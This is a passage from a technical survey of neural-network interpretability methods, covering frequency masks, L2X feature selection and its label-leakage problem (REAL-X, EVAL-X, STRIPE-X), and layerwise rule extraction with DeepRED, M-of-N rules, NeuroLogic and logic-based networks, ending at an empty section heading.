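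The claim that shortcuts transfer between networks has a similar problem. Shunxin Wang and colleagues gave a transformer images reduced to the frequencies they had ranked for the ResNet-18 trained with stylised images. The transformer recognised 92% of the container ships, but the ResNet-18 had recognised only 6% of them from the same frequencies. The frequencies evidently contain information about ships, but the result cannot show that the two networks share a shortcut.

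Even a set of frequencies that preserves a network's outputs may mean nothing to a reader. In *Understanding robustness and generalization of artificial neural networks through Fourier masks*, Karantzas, Besier and colleagues (2022) trained a VGG-11 on five ImageNet categories and froze its weights. For each image, they searched for a mask that suppressed as many frequencies as possible while leaving the loss almost unchanged. The masks kept very few frequencies, yet the network performed as well on the masked images as on the originals. People could not recognise the masked images and saw only texture-like patterns. When the researchers instead removed those frequencies and kept all the others, people could still recognise the images, but the network's performance dropped by about 45%.

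The masks identify frequencies that matter to the network's output, and the network doesn't need to be retrained. But they don't provide a reason that a person could put into words. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, even the top 5% is about 2,500 entries, and each describes a wave that crosses the whole image, so nobody can point to one as they could to a wheel or a beak. Repeated searches in the 2025 study also found different sets of frequencies that produced similar visual patterns, so the list is not unique.

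Describing the pattern is therefore more useful than listing the frequencies. For zebras, the pattern is stripes, and Shunxin Wang and colleagues showed that their network also classified a person in zebra-print clothes as a zebra with high confidence. One photograph is weak evidence, but a reader can now understand the claim and test it, for example with striped curtains or with zebras whose stripes have been edited out.

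## Selecting the input features behind a single prediction

Readers can judge whether a patch of an image is a good reason for a prediction more easily than they can interpret a list of frequencies. *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song et al., 2018) introduced L2X, which picks out a few patches of an image, or a few words of a text, for each prediction of a trained classifier. L2X trains a second network, the selector, to choose the *k* features that together give the most information about the classifier's output, where *k* is set by the user. A feature is any separate part of the input, such as a word, a pixel or a block of pixels.

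Earlier methods such as LIME and SHAP explain a prediction by running the classifier on thousands of altered copies of the input. L2X must first train a selector, but the selector then picks the features for each new input in a single pass.

### Information about the output

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a classifier labels half of a set of images "3" and the rest "8". Someone who has not seen an image has one bit of uncertainty about the classifier's label, as with a coin toss. A patch of the image that determines the label provides one bit of information. A patch that makes one label 90% likely leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so it provides 0.53 bits. A patch that leaves both labels equally likely provides none.

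Let *X* be the input, *S* the set of *k* features that the selector chooses for it, *X*ₛ their values and *Y* the classifier's output. L2X looks for the selector that maximises the mutual information

*I*(*X*ₛ; *Y*).

The measure applies to the selected features as a group. In one of Chen and colleagues' artificial data sets, the output depends on the product of two numbers, so the numbers are informative only together.

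Nobody can calculate this quantity directly for a real classifier, because it requires the probability of each output given only the selected features, and the classifier accepts only complete inputs. There are also too many possible selections, since choosing four patches out of 49 allows 211,876 combinations for every image.

### The bound and the relaxation

Apart from a constant that the selector cannot affect, the mutual information equals the average of log *P*(*Y* | *X*ₛ), where *P* is the unknown probability. Chen and colleagues replace *P* with an estimate *Q* from another network, the predictor, which receives the input with all unselected features set to zero. For any *Q*,

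average of log *P*(*Y* | *X*ₛ) ≥ average of log *Q*(*Y* | *X*ₛ),

and the two sides are equal only if *Q* matches *P*. The reason is that a forecaster who is scored by the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome does best by stating the true odds. If the true probability of a 3 is 90%, a forecast of 90% scores −0.33 on average and a forecast of 60% scores −0.55. The right-hand side is therefore a lower bound (a "variational" bound, because it holds for a whole family of estimates), and training raises it by adjusting the selector and the predictor together.

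Training works by small changes to the weights, but a feature is either in the selection or out of it. L2X therefore uses a softened selection. The selector assigns each feature *i* a probability *p*ᵢ. The method adds a random number *G*ᵢ to its logarithm and turns the results into weights that sum to 1:

*C*ᵢ = exp((log *p*ᵢ + *G*ᵢ) / τ) / (sum over all features *j* of exp((log *p*ⱼ + *G*ⱼ) / τ)).

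The temperature τ controls how strongly the weights favor the feature with the highest noisy score. If there are only two features and their noisy scores differ by 0.5, the weights are 0.62 and 0.38 at a temperature of 1, but 0.993 and 0.007 at 0.1, the value that Chen and colleagues used. Even at 0.1, the weights change smoothly with the selector's parameters. L2X repeats the draw *k* times, keeps each feature's largest weight across the draws and multiplies the input by the result. After training, it drops the random numbers and takes the *k* features with the highest scores.

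### Film reviews and handwritten digits

Chen and colleagues tested L2X on a convolutional network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Its filters slide along the text and cover three words at a time. The network classified 90% of test reviews correctly. These reviews average 231 words, and L2X selected ten from each (*k* = 10). To measure a form of fidelity, the researchers blanked out all the other words and reran the original network. Its answer stayed the same for over 90% of reviews.

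Chen and colleagues also showed the ten words to people and asked them to infer the sentiment. On 500 reviews, people agreed with the network 84.4% of the time, compared with 83.3% when they read whole reviews. The researchers counted selections that people found neutral as neither positive nor negative, and did not report how many there were.

The image experiment used a small convolutional network that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s with 99.7% accuracy. Each 28 by 28 pixel image was divided into a 7 by 7 grid of patches. L2X selected four of the 49 patches, and the network gave its original answer from those patches alone for 95.8% of test images. Many of the selected patches lay where a 3 and an 8 differ.

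Chen and colleagues reported no baseline for these review and digit figures, neither a rival method nor random selection, so it is unclear how close any four reasonably central patches would have come to 95.8%. They compared L2X with five other methods, including LIME and SHAP, only on artificial data for which they knew the relevant features. L2X did best on two of the four sets and was among the best on the other two.

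### Answers hidden in the selection

The selector receives the whole input, so it can compute the answer and encode it in its choice of features. For example, if *k* = 1 and the predictor can identify which pixel it has received, the position of that pixel can encode the answer.

| Image | Selected pixel | Value of that pixel | Predictor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 3 | Top left | Black | 3 |
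| Every 8 | Bottom right | Black | 8 |

The predictor is right 100% of the time if the selector recognises every digit. But both corners are black in practically every image, so the pixels show nothing about the digit. A person who saw a black corner and did not know the code could only guess. (L2X sets unselected pixels to zero, so this particular code fails if black is also stored as zero. The selector could use brighter pixels instead.)

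*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) showed that training the two networks together encourages such codes. The predictor learns from the positions of the selected features as well as their values, so training rewards information in either, although *I*(*X*ₛ; *Y*) was meant to measure only the information in the values. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that L2X can be interpreted in terms of mutual information only if the predictor's probabilities are the true ones given the selected values.

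The position of a single selected pixel can encode a digit's label, because choosing one pixel out of 784 can carry up to 9.6 bits and distinguishing ten digits takes only 3.3. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, a jointly trained method that penalises extra features does best by selecting at most one.

The same thing happens in text models. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) give an admittedly cherry-picked example in which the selector chose only a full stop to represent a positive beer review. Their remedy is to add a third network that searches for selections that push the predictor towards a wrong class, and to train the predictor to treat those selections as uninformative. They tested it on text and graphs, not images.

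#### REAL-X

Jethani and colleagues' remedy, REAL-X, trains the predictor on random selections in which each feature has an even chance of being included. Because these selections are unrelated to the label, the predictor cannot learn to infer the label from which features were selected. REAL-X then trains the selector to find the smallest set of features from which this predictor gives the right answer. Their test, EVAL-X, also trains a separate evaluator on random selections, then measures how well it classifies from the features a method has chosen.

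They compared four methods on all ten handwritten digits. INVASE is an earlier joint method that lets the number of features vary, and BASE-X is a version of REAL-X with joint training. A network given whole images reached 97.8% accuracy, and for each method they used the setting with the fewest features that kept accuracy within 5% of that.

| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
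|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's score under EVAL-X is close to the 10% expected from guessing, so almost all of its 96.0% came from the code. This does not overturn the 95.8% for 3s and 8s, because Chen and colleagues used four patches instead of one pixel and gave them to the original network, which never trained with the selector and so could not have learned a code.

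REAL-X has an advantage in this comparison because its predictor is trained in almost the same way as the evaluator. An experiment on chest X-rays provides more independent evidence. The researchers trained convolutional networks to distinguish X-rays showing enlarged hearts from normal ones, using about equal numbers of each. L2X's own predictor reached 75.0% from ten selected blocks, but the evaluator reached only 54.0% from the same blocks. Two radiologists ranked the selections for 50 X-rays by whether they contained enough information for the diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, compared with 2.29 for BASE-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X.

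### A definition of encoding

A selection can also hide information without using an arbitrary code. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, offer a definition that covers these cases too. Let *v* be a set of features and *a* their values. An explanation encodes if, for some selections that actually occur,

*P*(*y* | *x*ᵥ = *a*, and the selector chose *v*) ≠ *P*(*y* | *x*ᵥ = *a*).

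The selector's choice of these features gives information about the label that their values do not. If there are equal numbers of 3s and 8s, the probability of a 3 given a black top-left pixel is about 50%. It rises to 100% once we know that the selector chose that pixel.

Puli and colleagues describe a subtler case in film reviews. A review calls the film "not great" and the reviewer's day "terrible". The selector uses the first phrase to classify the review as negative, then selects "terrible" because that word is a stronger sign of a negative review. The selected word looks like a sensible reason for the prediction, even though it describes the reviewer's day rather than the film.

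This may have improved L2X's result on film reviews. The original network could not have learned a code based on positions, but the selector could still work out that the network would call a mixed review negative and then pick out the negative words. That would help explain why people predicted the network's answer slightly better from ten words than from the whole review, although removing distracting words could have had the same effect.

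#### Which scores detect it

Another kind of encoding hides the feature that determines which other features matter. For example, suppose a label depends on three coins, *a*, *b* and *c*. The label matches *a* 90% of the time when *c* is heads, and matches *b* 90% of the time when *c* is tails. A selector shows *a* in the first case and *b* in the second, but never shows *c*.

Two existing scores, ROAR and FRESH, measure how much information the unselected features carry about the label, and the best score means they carry none. In the coin example, the two remaining coins carry no information about the label without the one that was removed. This selector therefore gets the best score, although a reader would never learn that *c* matters.

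EVAL-X does better, but its scores can still be misleading. Over all tosses, *a* matches the label 70% of the time, so an evaluator that sees only *a* gives the matching label a probability of 70%. The selector shows *a* only when it is the relevant coin, so the evaluator's prediction is right 90% of the time. A selector that always shows *a* reaches only 70%, and one that always shows *c* reaches 50%, although neither hides information in its choice of coin. Showing *c* together with the relevant coin gives the best EVAL-X score, because the evaluator can then assign the correct probability of 90%.

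Puli and colleagues call EVAL-X a weak detector because its highest-scoring explanation never encodes. A strong detector would rank every explanation that encodes below every one that does not. They built one, STRIPE-X, by subtracting a penalty:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × (information that the choice adds about the label once the values are known).

The penalty is zero only when there is no encoding, and a large enough α makes the ranking correct in theory. They used α = 20.

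They tested the scores on 64-by-64-pixel images made of four patches. The two right-hand patches each showed a cat or a dog, and a colour in the top-left patch determined which of the two animals gave the label. Scores closer to zero are better, and random guessing gives −0.69.

| Selected patches | Encodes? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| The colour and the relevant animal | No | −0.34 | −0.38 |
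| Always the bottom-right animal | No | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Only the relevant animal | Yes | −0.41 | −0.87 |
| A patch whose position is a code | Yes | −0.69 | −5.95 |

When Puli and colleagues ran REAL-X on these images with a limit of one patch, it selected only the relevant animal in every image. REAL-X therefore also encodes, although it was designed to prevent encoding. The one-patch limit contributed to this, because REAL-X could not select both the colour and the animal.

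*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows that the weakness of EVAL-X matters on real text. Its explanations used only a classifier's answers and a count-based measure of which words go with which label, yet ten words per film review were enough to reach 83.7% accuracy under EVAL-X. STRIPE-X is harder to fool in theory, but it has to estimate both its parts with trained networks. So, as *Don't be fooled* (2023) explains, a surprisingly high score from an imperfect evaluator may come from leaked information or from estimation error.

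In *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024) address the selector rather than the score. They prove that a selection leaks nothing if and only if its probability depends solely on the values of the selected features. The corner pixels fail this condition because the selector uses the rest of the image to choose between them. Their method, SUWR, reveals features in rounds, bases each choice only on the features already revealed, and never removes a feature. This rules out leakage, but SUWR has to make its first choice without any information from the image, which is a serious limitation with photographs because the object could be anywhere.

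### Larger images

Vandenhirtz and Vogt (2025) report the strongest test of REAL-X on large images in *From Pixels to Perception*. They used photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, with a convolutional selector and a small transformer as the classifier. They compared REAL-X with an evenly spaced grid of pixels, chosen without regard to what matters in a particular image, and with their own method, P2P, which selects whole regions of similar pixels. ImageNet-9 is a subset of ImageNet with nine broad categories and outlines of the objects.

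| Input to the classifier | Accuracy, ImageNet (half the pixels) | Accuracy, ImageNet-9 (30% of pixels) | Selected pixels on the object, ImageNet-9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 71.2% | 94.5% | – |
| Evenly spaced pixels | 70.7% | 93.9% | – |
| REAL-X | 69.1% | 89.3% | 56.1% |
| P2P | 68.7% | 94.4% | 69.3% |

The evenly spaced pixels did better than REAL-X on both data sets. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are so similar that a classifier can do without most of them if the rest cover the whole image. High accuracy from a small share of the pixels is therefore no evidence that a method has found the important ones. REAL-X's selections were still somewhat meaningful, since 56.1% of its pixels lay on the object, compared with 38.5% for a random selection.

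Vandenhirtz and Vogt suspect that REAL-X struggles because its classifier trains on random selections and cannot adapt to the structured ones that the selector produces. But training the classifier separately from the selector also prevents it from learning a code, and P2P loses this protection by training both networks together again. P2P's regions are easier to look at and more often cover the object, but a region that follows the outline of a dog could reveal the answer by its shape, whatever pixels it contains. The researchers tested P2P by adding its most important pixels to a black image and recording how soon the classifier returned to its original answer. This test would not expose a code because it uses the same classifier that trained with the selector.

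In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) try to prevent codes while keeping joint training. They replace unselected features with values drawn at random from the same feature in other examples, instead of zeros, so that the predictor cannot easily tell which features are original. On artificial data with a feature like coin *c*, their method and REAL-X both identified that feature in a median of 100% of cases, compared with about 58% for L2X and 51% for INVASE.

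Their only test on images used handwritten 3s and 8s. Judged by eye, only Hide&Seek and REAL-X consistently marked the left-hand arcs that distinguish an 8 from a 3. Larger images could be harder for Hide&Seek because it draws each replacement pixel without regard to its neighbours. In a photograph, such a pixel would often stand out as a speck, and the predictor could learn to recognise the specks. Ellinson and colleagues' guarantee against leakage requires replacements that fit the selected features, which they acknowledge are difficult to produce.

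None of these remedies has been shown to select features reliably in large photographs. P2P and Hide&Seek also learn from true labels and make their own predictions, so their selections, unlike L2X's, do not explain an existing convolutional network. Puli and colleagues note that researchers often fail to distinguish clearly between these two kinds of method.

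## Extracting rules layer by layer

L2X can pick out the patches that a prediction depends on, but it doesn't show how the network combines them. Decompositional rule extraction looks for that combination in the network's units, one layer at a time. *DeepRED* (Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, 2016) extended an earlier algorithm, CRED, to networks with several hidden layers (the layers between the input and the output).

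### From CRED to DeepRED

CRED, which Sato and Tsukimoto published in 2001, handles a single hidden layer. It runs the training examples through the network, records the hidden units' activations and grows a decision tree that predicts the network's output from them. Each path through the tree becomes a rule, such as

if h₁ ≤ 0.6 and h₂ > 0.5, then class 1.

CRED then grows another tree for each condition, this time with tests on the inputs. Zilke (2015), in *Extracting Rules from Deep Neural Networks*, works through an example with two inputs, i₀ and i₁:

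| Condition | Holds if |
|---|---|
| h₁ ≤ 0.6 | i₀ ≤ 0.4 |
| h₂ > 0.5 | i₀ > 0.5, or i₀ ≤ 0.5 and i₁ = a, or i₀ ≤ 0.5 and i₁ = b |

Substituting these into the rule for class 1 gives three new rules. One of them requires i₀ to be both at most 0.4 and above 0.5, so CRED deletes it. The other two simplify to "if i₀ ≤ 0.4 and i₁ = a" and "if i₀ ≤ 0.4 and i₁ = b".

DeepRED grows trees in the same way for every hidden layer, starting with the last. It then substitutes the rules into each other one layer at a time, deleting impossible rules and redundant conditions after each step. Before growing the trees, it can drop inputs that the network barely needs.

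Exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, shows how the hidden layer helps. A network can compute it with two hidden units:

h₁ = x₁ or x₂

h₂ = x₁ and x₂

y = h₁ and not h₂

The output is true if h₁ is true and h₂ is false. There are two ways to make h₁ true and two ways to make h₂ false, so substitution gives four combinations:

| | h₂ is false because x₁ is false | h₂ is false because x₂ is false |
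|---|---|---|
| h₁ is true because x₁ is true | Impossible | x₁ and not x₂ |
| h₁ is true because x₂ is true | x₂ and not x₁ | Impossible |

The two remaining rules describe exclusive-or exactly.

### Results on five small networks

Zilke and colleagues tested DeepRED on five networks, none of them convolutional. One network classified images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, but it had only 15 hidden units and only distinguished 1s from other digits.

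| Data set | Task | Units per layer | Network's test accuracy | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1s against other digits | 784-10-5-2 | 98.8% | 4 of 21 |
| Letter | One letter against the rest | 16-40-30-26 | 97.3% | 26 of 36 |
| Artificial I | A rule that compares inputs with each other | 5-10-5-2 | 99.4% | 11 of 36 |
| Artificial II | A rule that suits a decision tree | 5-10-5-2 | 99.0% | 23 of 36 |
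| XOR | Exclusive-or of eight inputs | 8-8-4-4-2-2-2 | 100% | 12 of 12 |

The runs differed in how far the trees could grow, how many inputs DeepRED dropped and how much data it received. About 46% of the runs hit the memory limit (10,000 MB) or the time limit (24 hours), mostly while merging rules. On MNIST, DeepRED never finished unless it dropped inputs first.

On the first artificial data set, DeepRED's best rules matched the network more closely than an ordinary decision tree trained on the network's inputs and answers, and they used far fewer conditions. On the second, the tree was clearly better.

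DeepRED's biggest success was on XOR, where the output is true if an odd number of the eight inputs are true. The ordinary tree never did better than guessing. DeepRED extracted rules from 150 of the 256 possible input combinations, and they matched the network on all 256. This worked because the network breaks the problem into small steps, and the examples only need to cover each step. The rule set had 128 rules with eight conditions each, or 1,024 conditions in all. No shorter set of plain if-then rules would be correct, although a person can describe the same function in one sentence.

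But the researchers had built this network by hand. In *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction*, González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz (2017) trained fully connected networks with the same layers and could not repeat the result. The extracted rules were right at most half the time on combinations that DeepRED had not seen. Most of the logic was between the inputs and the first hidden layer, where each rule depended on most of the inputs.

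González and colleagues then retrained networks to use fewer connections. They tested this on 20 logical functions, with a quarter of the input combinations available for extraction. Rules from the retrained networks beat an ordinary decision tree on 16 of the 20, while rules from the original networks did not differ significantly from the tree. Extraction still failed on eight-input XOR. DeepRED therefore benefits from a network's structure only if training has produced one that suits the method. Rules extracted after retraining also explain the retrained network rather than the original.

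### Why rule sets explode

Suppose a rule has three conditions, and each condition has two alternative rules in the layer below, each with three conditions. Substituting one alternative for each condition gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rules. Each has nine conditions, so if these also have two alternatives each, the next substitution turns each rule into 2⁹ = 512 rules.

| Substitutions | Rules | Conditions per rule |
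|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 8 | 9 |
| 2 | 8 × 2⁹ = 4,096 | 27 |
| 3 | 4,096 × 2²⁷ ≈ 550 billion | 81 |

These are upper limits, because many of the rules will be impossible or redundant, as half of them were in the exclusive-or example. But a program has to generate the combinations before it can delete them, and two alternatives per condition is a low estimate when DeepRED's trees can be ten levels deep.

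Leaving the rules separate would keep them fewer and shorter. The trees involved in two substitutions would give 1 + 6 + 36 = 43 rules with three conditions each, instead of 4,096 rules with 27 conditions each. But the reader would then have to follow the logic through hidden units that have no obvious meaning, which substitution was supposed to prevent.

REM-D improves on DeepRED by using a newer tree learner and merging rules as soon as it generates them, according to *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023). These changes make the rule sets smaller and more faithful. However, *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* points out that REM-D's running time is still exponential, and introduces an alternative called ECLAIRE.

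### M-of-N rules

Part of the problem is that plain conjunctions poorly describe a unit that adds up evidence. An M-of-N rule, a format that dates from the 1990s, is true if at least M of its N conditions hold. For example, "at least 3 of these 5 conditions" replaces ten conjunctions, one for each way of choosing three conditions from five. Such a rule resembles a unit whose weights are all equal.

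In *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020) used M-of-N rules to find out which layers of a convolutional network can be described briefly and accurately. They explained each unit by the units that feed into it, without substituting one layer's rules into another's. They took the input activations from the network itself, so errors in one layer's rules did not affect the next layer's.

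Their search for a rule works as follows:

1. Choose a threshold for the target unit that gives as much information as possible about the network's output.
2. Choose a threshold for each input unit that gives as much information as possible about whether the target is above its own threshold. Negate the condition if the connecting weight is negative.
3. Sort the conditions by the size of their weights, largest first.
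4. For every N, take the first N conditions and try every M from 1 to N.

With 128 inputs, this takes 8,256 rules, whereas there are 2¹²⁸ possible subsets of conditions. For a convolutional layer, the researchers extracted one rule per filter, at the position in the image where its activation gave the most information about the output. (A later section covers rules that treat a whole filter as one condition.)

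The search picks the rule with the lowest loss:

loss = error + β × complexity.

Error is the share of test images on which the rule and the unit disagree. Complexity depends on the rule's length when written out as conjunctions. A 3-of-5 rule becomes ten conjunctions of three conditions each, so its length is 30. Complexity is the logarithm of this length divided by the logarithm of the greatest length possible with the available inputs, which gives a number from 0 to 1. Raising β favours shorter rules.

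#### The last layer and the layers before it

The main experiment used three small networks trained on MNIST. Each had two convolutional layers with 16 and 8 filters, a dense layer of 128 units and a softmax layer, which turns the scores for the ten digits into probabilities. One network set negative activations to zero in its convolutional layers. Another used tanh, which maps activations to between −1 and 1. The third learned its first three layers as an autoencoder, by reconstructing images without using their labels.

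In the first two networks, only the softmax layer had rules that were both short and accurate. Rules with as few as 3 of the 128 units often exceeded 99% accuracy, which here means agreement with the unit. Odense and d'Avila Garcez then trained networks on two more data sets, portraits of faces (Olivetti) and small pictures of clothes (Fashion MNIST), and found similar results for the last layer:

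| Data set | Accuracy, β = 0 | Complexity | Accuracy, β = 0.1 | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olivetti faces | 100% | 0.03 | 99.9% | 0.024 |
| MNIST | 99.6% | 0.7 | 98.7% | 0.06 |
| Fashion MNIST | 99.3% | 0.28 | 98.8% | 0.06 |

With 128 inputs, a complexity of 0.06 corresponds to roughly a 4-of-8 rule, which is short enough to read. A complexity of 0.7 corresponds to about 10²⁷ conditions when written out. The penalty therefore made the MNIST rules much simpler, with a loss of less than one percentage point.

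As with Diederich's news articles, always answering "no" would score about 90% if each rule separates one digit from the other nine, and 97.5% for Olivetti, which has 40 people. Errors can also add up across rules. If each of ten rules is wrong on 1.3% of images, at least one rule could be wrong on as many as 13% of them.

Odense and d'Avila Garcez also made 1,000 adversarial images that the MNIST network misclassified. When they replaced its last layer with the most complex rules, the modified network classified 376 of them correctly. They suggest that the rules may be more robust. But the rules failed as an explanation on the adversarial images, because they disagreed with the original network on at least 376 of them, so their fidelity was at most 62.4%.

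The inner layers were harder to describe. The dense layer was the hardest in the first two networks, and more complex rules did not remove the error. The researchers believe that its units have many inputs that hardly matter individually but do matter together. In the tanh network, the rules for the first three layers could be much shorter without losing much accuracy. In the autoencoder, by contrast, the inner layers were generally easier to describe, but the softmax layer had no accurate rules of any length.

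The good result for the last layer is therefore of limited use. A rule may explain the choice of a digit in terms of just three units, but those units belong to the dense layer, which has no satisfactory rules.

#### Whether general rule extraction is impossible

Odense and d'Avila Garcez suggest that rule extraction "may be impossible" as a general way to explain a network's internal logic. Their results support this for short M-of-N rules in small networks trained on digits. If a unit depends on hundreds of weak inputs, no short list of conditions in any format will describe it well. But three features of their method could also have caused the remaining error.

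One limitation is that the rules use a single threshold for each input. Suppose a unit adds two activations and becomes active when the sum exceeds 10. If both inputs have a threshold of 5, no rule of any length can separate the pairs (6, 2) and (9, 2), because in both pairs the first number is above the threshold and the second is below it. Yet only the second pair activates the unit. DeepRED can separate them because its trees may test the same unit against several thresholds.

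M-of-N rules also give all their conditions equal weight. The unit in the first section with weights of 3, 2 and 2 is active if *a* is on together with *b* or *c*. The rule "at least 2 of *a*, *b* and *c*" wrongly includes the case where only *b* and *c* are on. Every other M-of-N rule gets at least one of the eight on/off combinations wrong.

The search may also miss the best rule. Sorting by weight finds the best rule if the inputs can take every combination of values, but not necessarily if they are correlated, as neighbouring pixels are. Odense and d'Avila Garcez checked their search against CORELS, a slower algorithm that finds optimal rules. At similar complexity, their rules were at most about three percentage points less accurate than those from CORELS. But this comparison used small fully connected networks, so it doesn't show how close the search came to the best rules for the convolutional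 networks.

The difficulty of describing a layer also depends partly on the network. The three networks differed in activation function or training, and these differences made the same layers easier or harder to describe. González and colleagues also made rules simpler by retraining. The experiments do not rule out accurate rules for networks trained differently, or accurate rules in a richer language, though such rules might not be short.

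### Rules from a single layer

NeuroLogic avoids the explosion by extracting rules from only one layer, without substitution. Geng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks*, applied it to ResNet-50. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories, they chose the 15 units in the last hidden layer that contributed most to the category's score. They gave each unit a threshold that separated the category's images from the rest as well as possible, so every image became a pattern of 15 true or false values. Each distinct pattern among the category's images then became a rule.

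These rules reached 71.27% accuracy, compared with 76.13% for ResNet-50 itself. That is impressive for a network of this size, but the rule set is far too large to read. With an average of 236 patterns per category, it has about 236 × 15 × 1,000 = 3.5 million conditions, more than the roughly 2 million weights in the layer it replaces. The researchers do not report fidelity for ResNet-50, so it is unclear how often the rules and the network agree.

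The MNIST experiment used a fully connected network with four layers of 256 units, which was too large for DeepRED. NeuroLogic's rules reached 89.38% accuracy on test images, compared with the network's 97.64%, and needed about 1,636 patterns per digit.

To find out what the units in ResNet-50 represent, Geng, Xu and colleagues covered the part of an image where a unit responded most strongly and checked whether its activation fell below the threshold. They then looked at these parts across many images and named them. This is the kind of test that a named condition needs, although the names are still the researchers' own. One resulting rule was

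if nose and ears and legs, then English springer.

All 892 springer images the researchers examined satisfied the rule. But ImageNet's other dog breeds also have noses, ears and legs, and the researchers do not report how many images of those breeds satisfied it. The rule may therefore explain why the network detected a dog but not why it classified the dog as a springer.

A later version of the method shortens the rules with a decision tree. Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *NEUROLOGIC*, tested it on four small non-image data sets, where its fidelity was between 90.3% and 92.7%. They conclude that it gives the most concise rules, but the comparison is doubtful. On a data set with ten measurements per example, they list ECLAIRE's average rule as having 1,513 conditions, which is probably the total for its 392 rules, or about four each. If the other figures are also totals, the rival method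 CGXPLAIN used fewer conditions on that data set than NeuroLogic, about 12 compared with about 22.

### Networks that can be read as formulas

A different approach is to train a network whose units already are logical operations. Łukasiewicz logic allows truth values anywhere between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and defines its operations by simple arithmetic:

not x = 1 − x

x or y = min(1, x + y)

x and y = max(0, x + y − 1)

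A unit can compute these exactly if its weights are −1, 0 or 1, its bias is a suitable whole number, and it clips its output to the range from 0 to 1. The exclusive-or network from earlier becomes

h₁ = clip(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = clip(x₁ + x₂ − 1), y = clip(h₁ − h₂).

If both inputs are 1, then h₁ and h₂ are both 1 and y is 0. If only one input is 1, then h₁ is 1, h₂ is 0 and y is 1. Anyone who knows the weights can write down the exact formula.

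Such a network is hard to train, because training works by small changes and whole numbers don't allow them. Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, compared three ways of pushing the weights towards whole numbers on six small data sets without images. Only one formula was exact throughout. It used the body shape and jacket colour of cartoon robots, and classified 97.2% of test cases correctly in a single training run. The average over ten runs was 71.4%, which was the highest average of any method on any data set.

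Units that match no logical operation need an approximation. Leandro's method tries many candidate formulas and keeps the closest. It scores similarity as e⁻ᵈ, where *d* is the average difference between the formula's outputs and the unit's, so a difference of 0.1 gives a score of about 0.90. One formula for heart disease used only five of 22 inputs and was 85.0% accurate. That accuracy is hard to reconcile with the paper's summary for the same training method, which gives an average of 60.0% over ten runs with no variation between them.

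Other researchers translate finished networks into logical formulas instead. *Neural networks as fuzzy logic formulas* (2026) shows how to turn units with whole-number weights into formulas that are equivalent within stated bounds. In *A Polynomial-Size Logical Twin for Neural Networks*, Preto and Finger (2026) translate whole networks exactly, including those with fractional weights. Their method requires inputs between 0 and 1, hidden units that set negative values to zero, and outputs clipped to the same range.

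Two earlier translation methods could produce formulas of exponential size. Preto and Finger avoid this by giving each unit its own variable instead of substituting. They add formulas that link each unit to the units before it, much like the 43 separate rules in the example above, so the size of the result grows only polynomially with the size of the network. On randomly generated networks, their method did much better than the other two.

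Networks of this kind can be translated exactly into logic, with perfect fidelity, but the resulting formula can be hard to read. A convolutional layer could in principle be translated too, since it also computes weighted sums, but it would need a variable for every filter at every position. Preto and Finger acknowledge that large formulas are not necessarily readable. They see a more immediate use in verification, where a program could prove from the formula that no small change to an input alters the network's answer.

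## Decision trees and logic rules over object parts

A rule about a network's units is easier to understand when each unit has a clear meaning. In *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018) therefore retrained networks to make each filter in the top convolutional layer respond to one part of an object, such as a bird's head. They then built a decision tree that shows how much each part contributes to a prediction. CoReX, a later method, keeps the network's filters unchanged and learns logic rules about how the regions they respond to are arranged.

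### Training each filter to match one part

A filter in an ordinary network may respond to both the head and the legs of a cat. Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017), in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, discourage this with an extra term in the training loss, which needs no labels for parts. The term compares each filter's map of activations with a set of templates, one for every position where the part could be. If the map is *n* by *n*, the template's value at a point *d* steps from the chosen position is

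*t* = τ × max(1 − β*d*/*n*, −1),

where τ is a small constant and β is about 4. For *n* = 8, the values in units of τ are 1 at the chosen position, 0.5 one step away, 0 at two steps, −0.5 at three and −1 from four steps on.

The method measures the match by multiplying each activation by the template value at the same point and adding up the products. A filter with an activation of 10 on the head and none elsewhere scores 10 with the head's template. If it also has an activation of 10 on the distant feet, the score is 10 − 10 = 0. Another template, which is negative everywhere, represents images without the part. The loss is lowest when every map clearly fits a single template, so it rewards filters that have one peak on images of one category and stay inactive on the rest.

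The network also applies a mask. It multiplies each map by the template centred on the strongest activation and sets negative results to zero, which removes activations far from the peak.

To check the result, the researchers measured how much the distance between a filter's peak and landmarks such as the head varies from image to image. For VGG-16 and six kinds of animal, this instability fell from 0.139 of the image diagonal to 0.096. However, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification*, also trained networks with the mask but without the extra loss, which reached 0.094. The loss did concentrate the activations before masking, raising the share inside the mask's positive area from 37% to 57%, but 43% still fell outside.

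#### What the training costs

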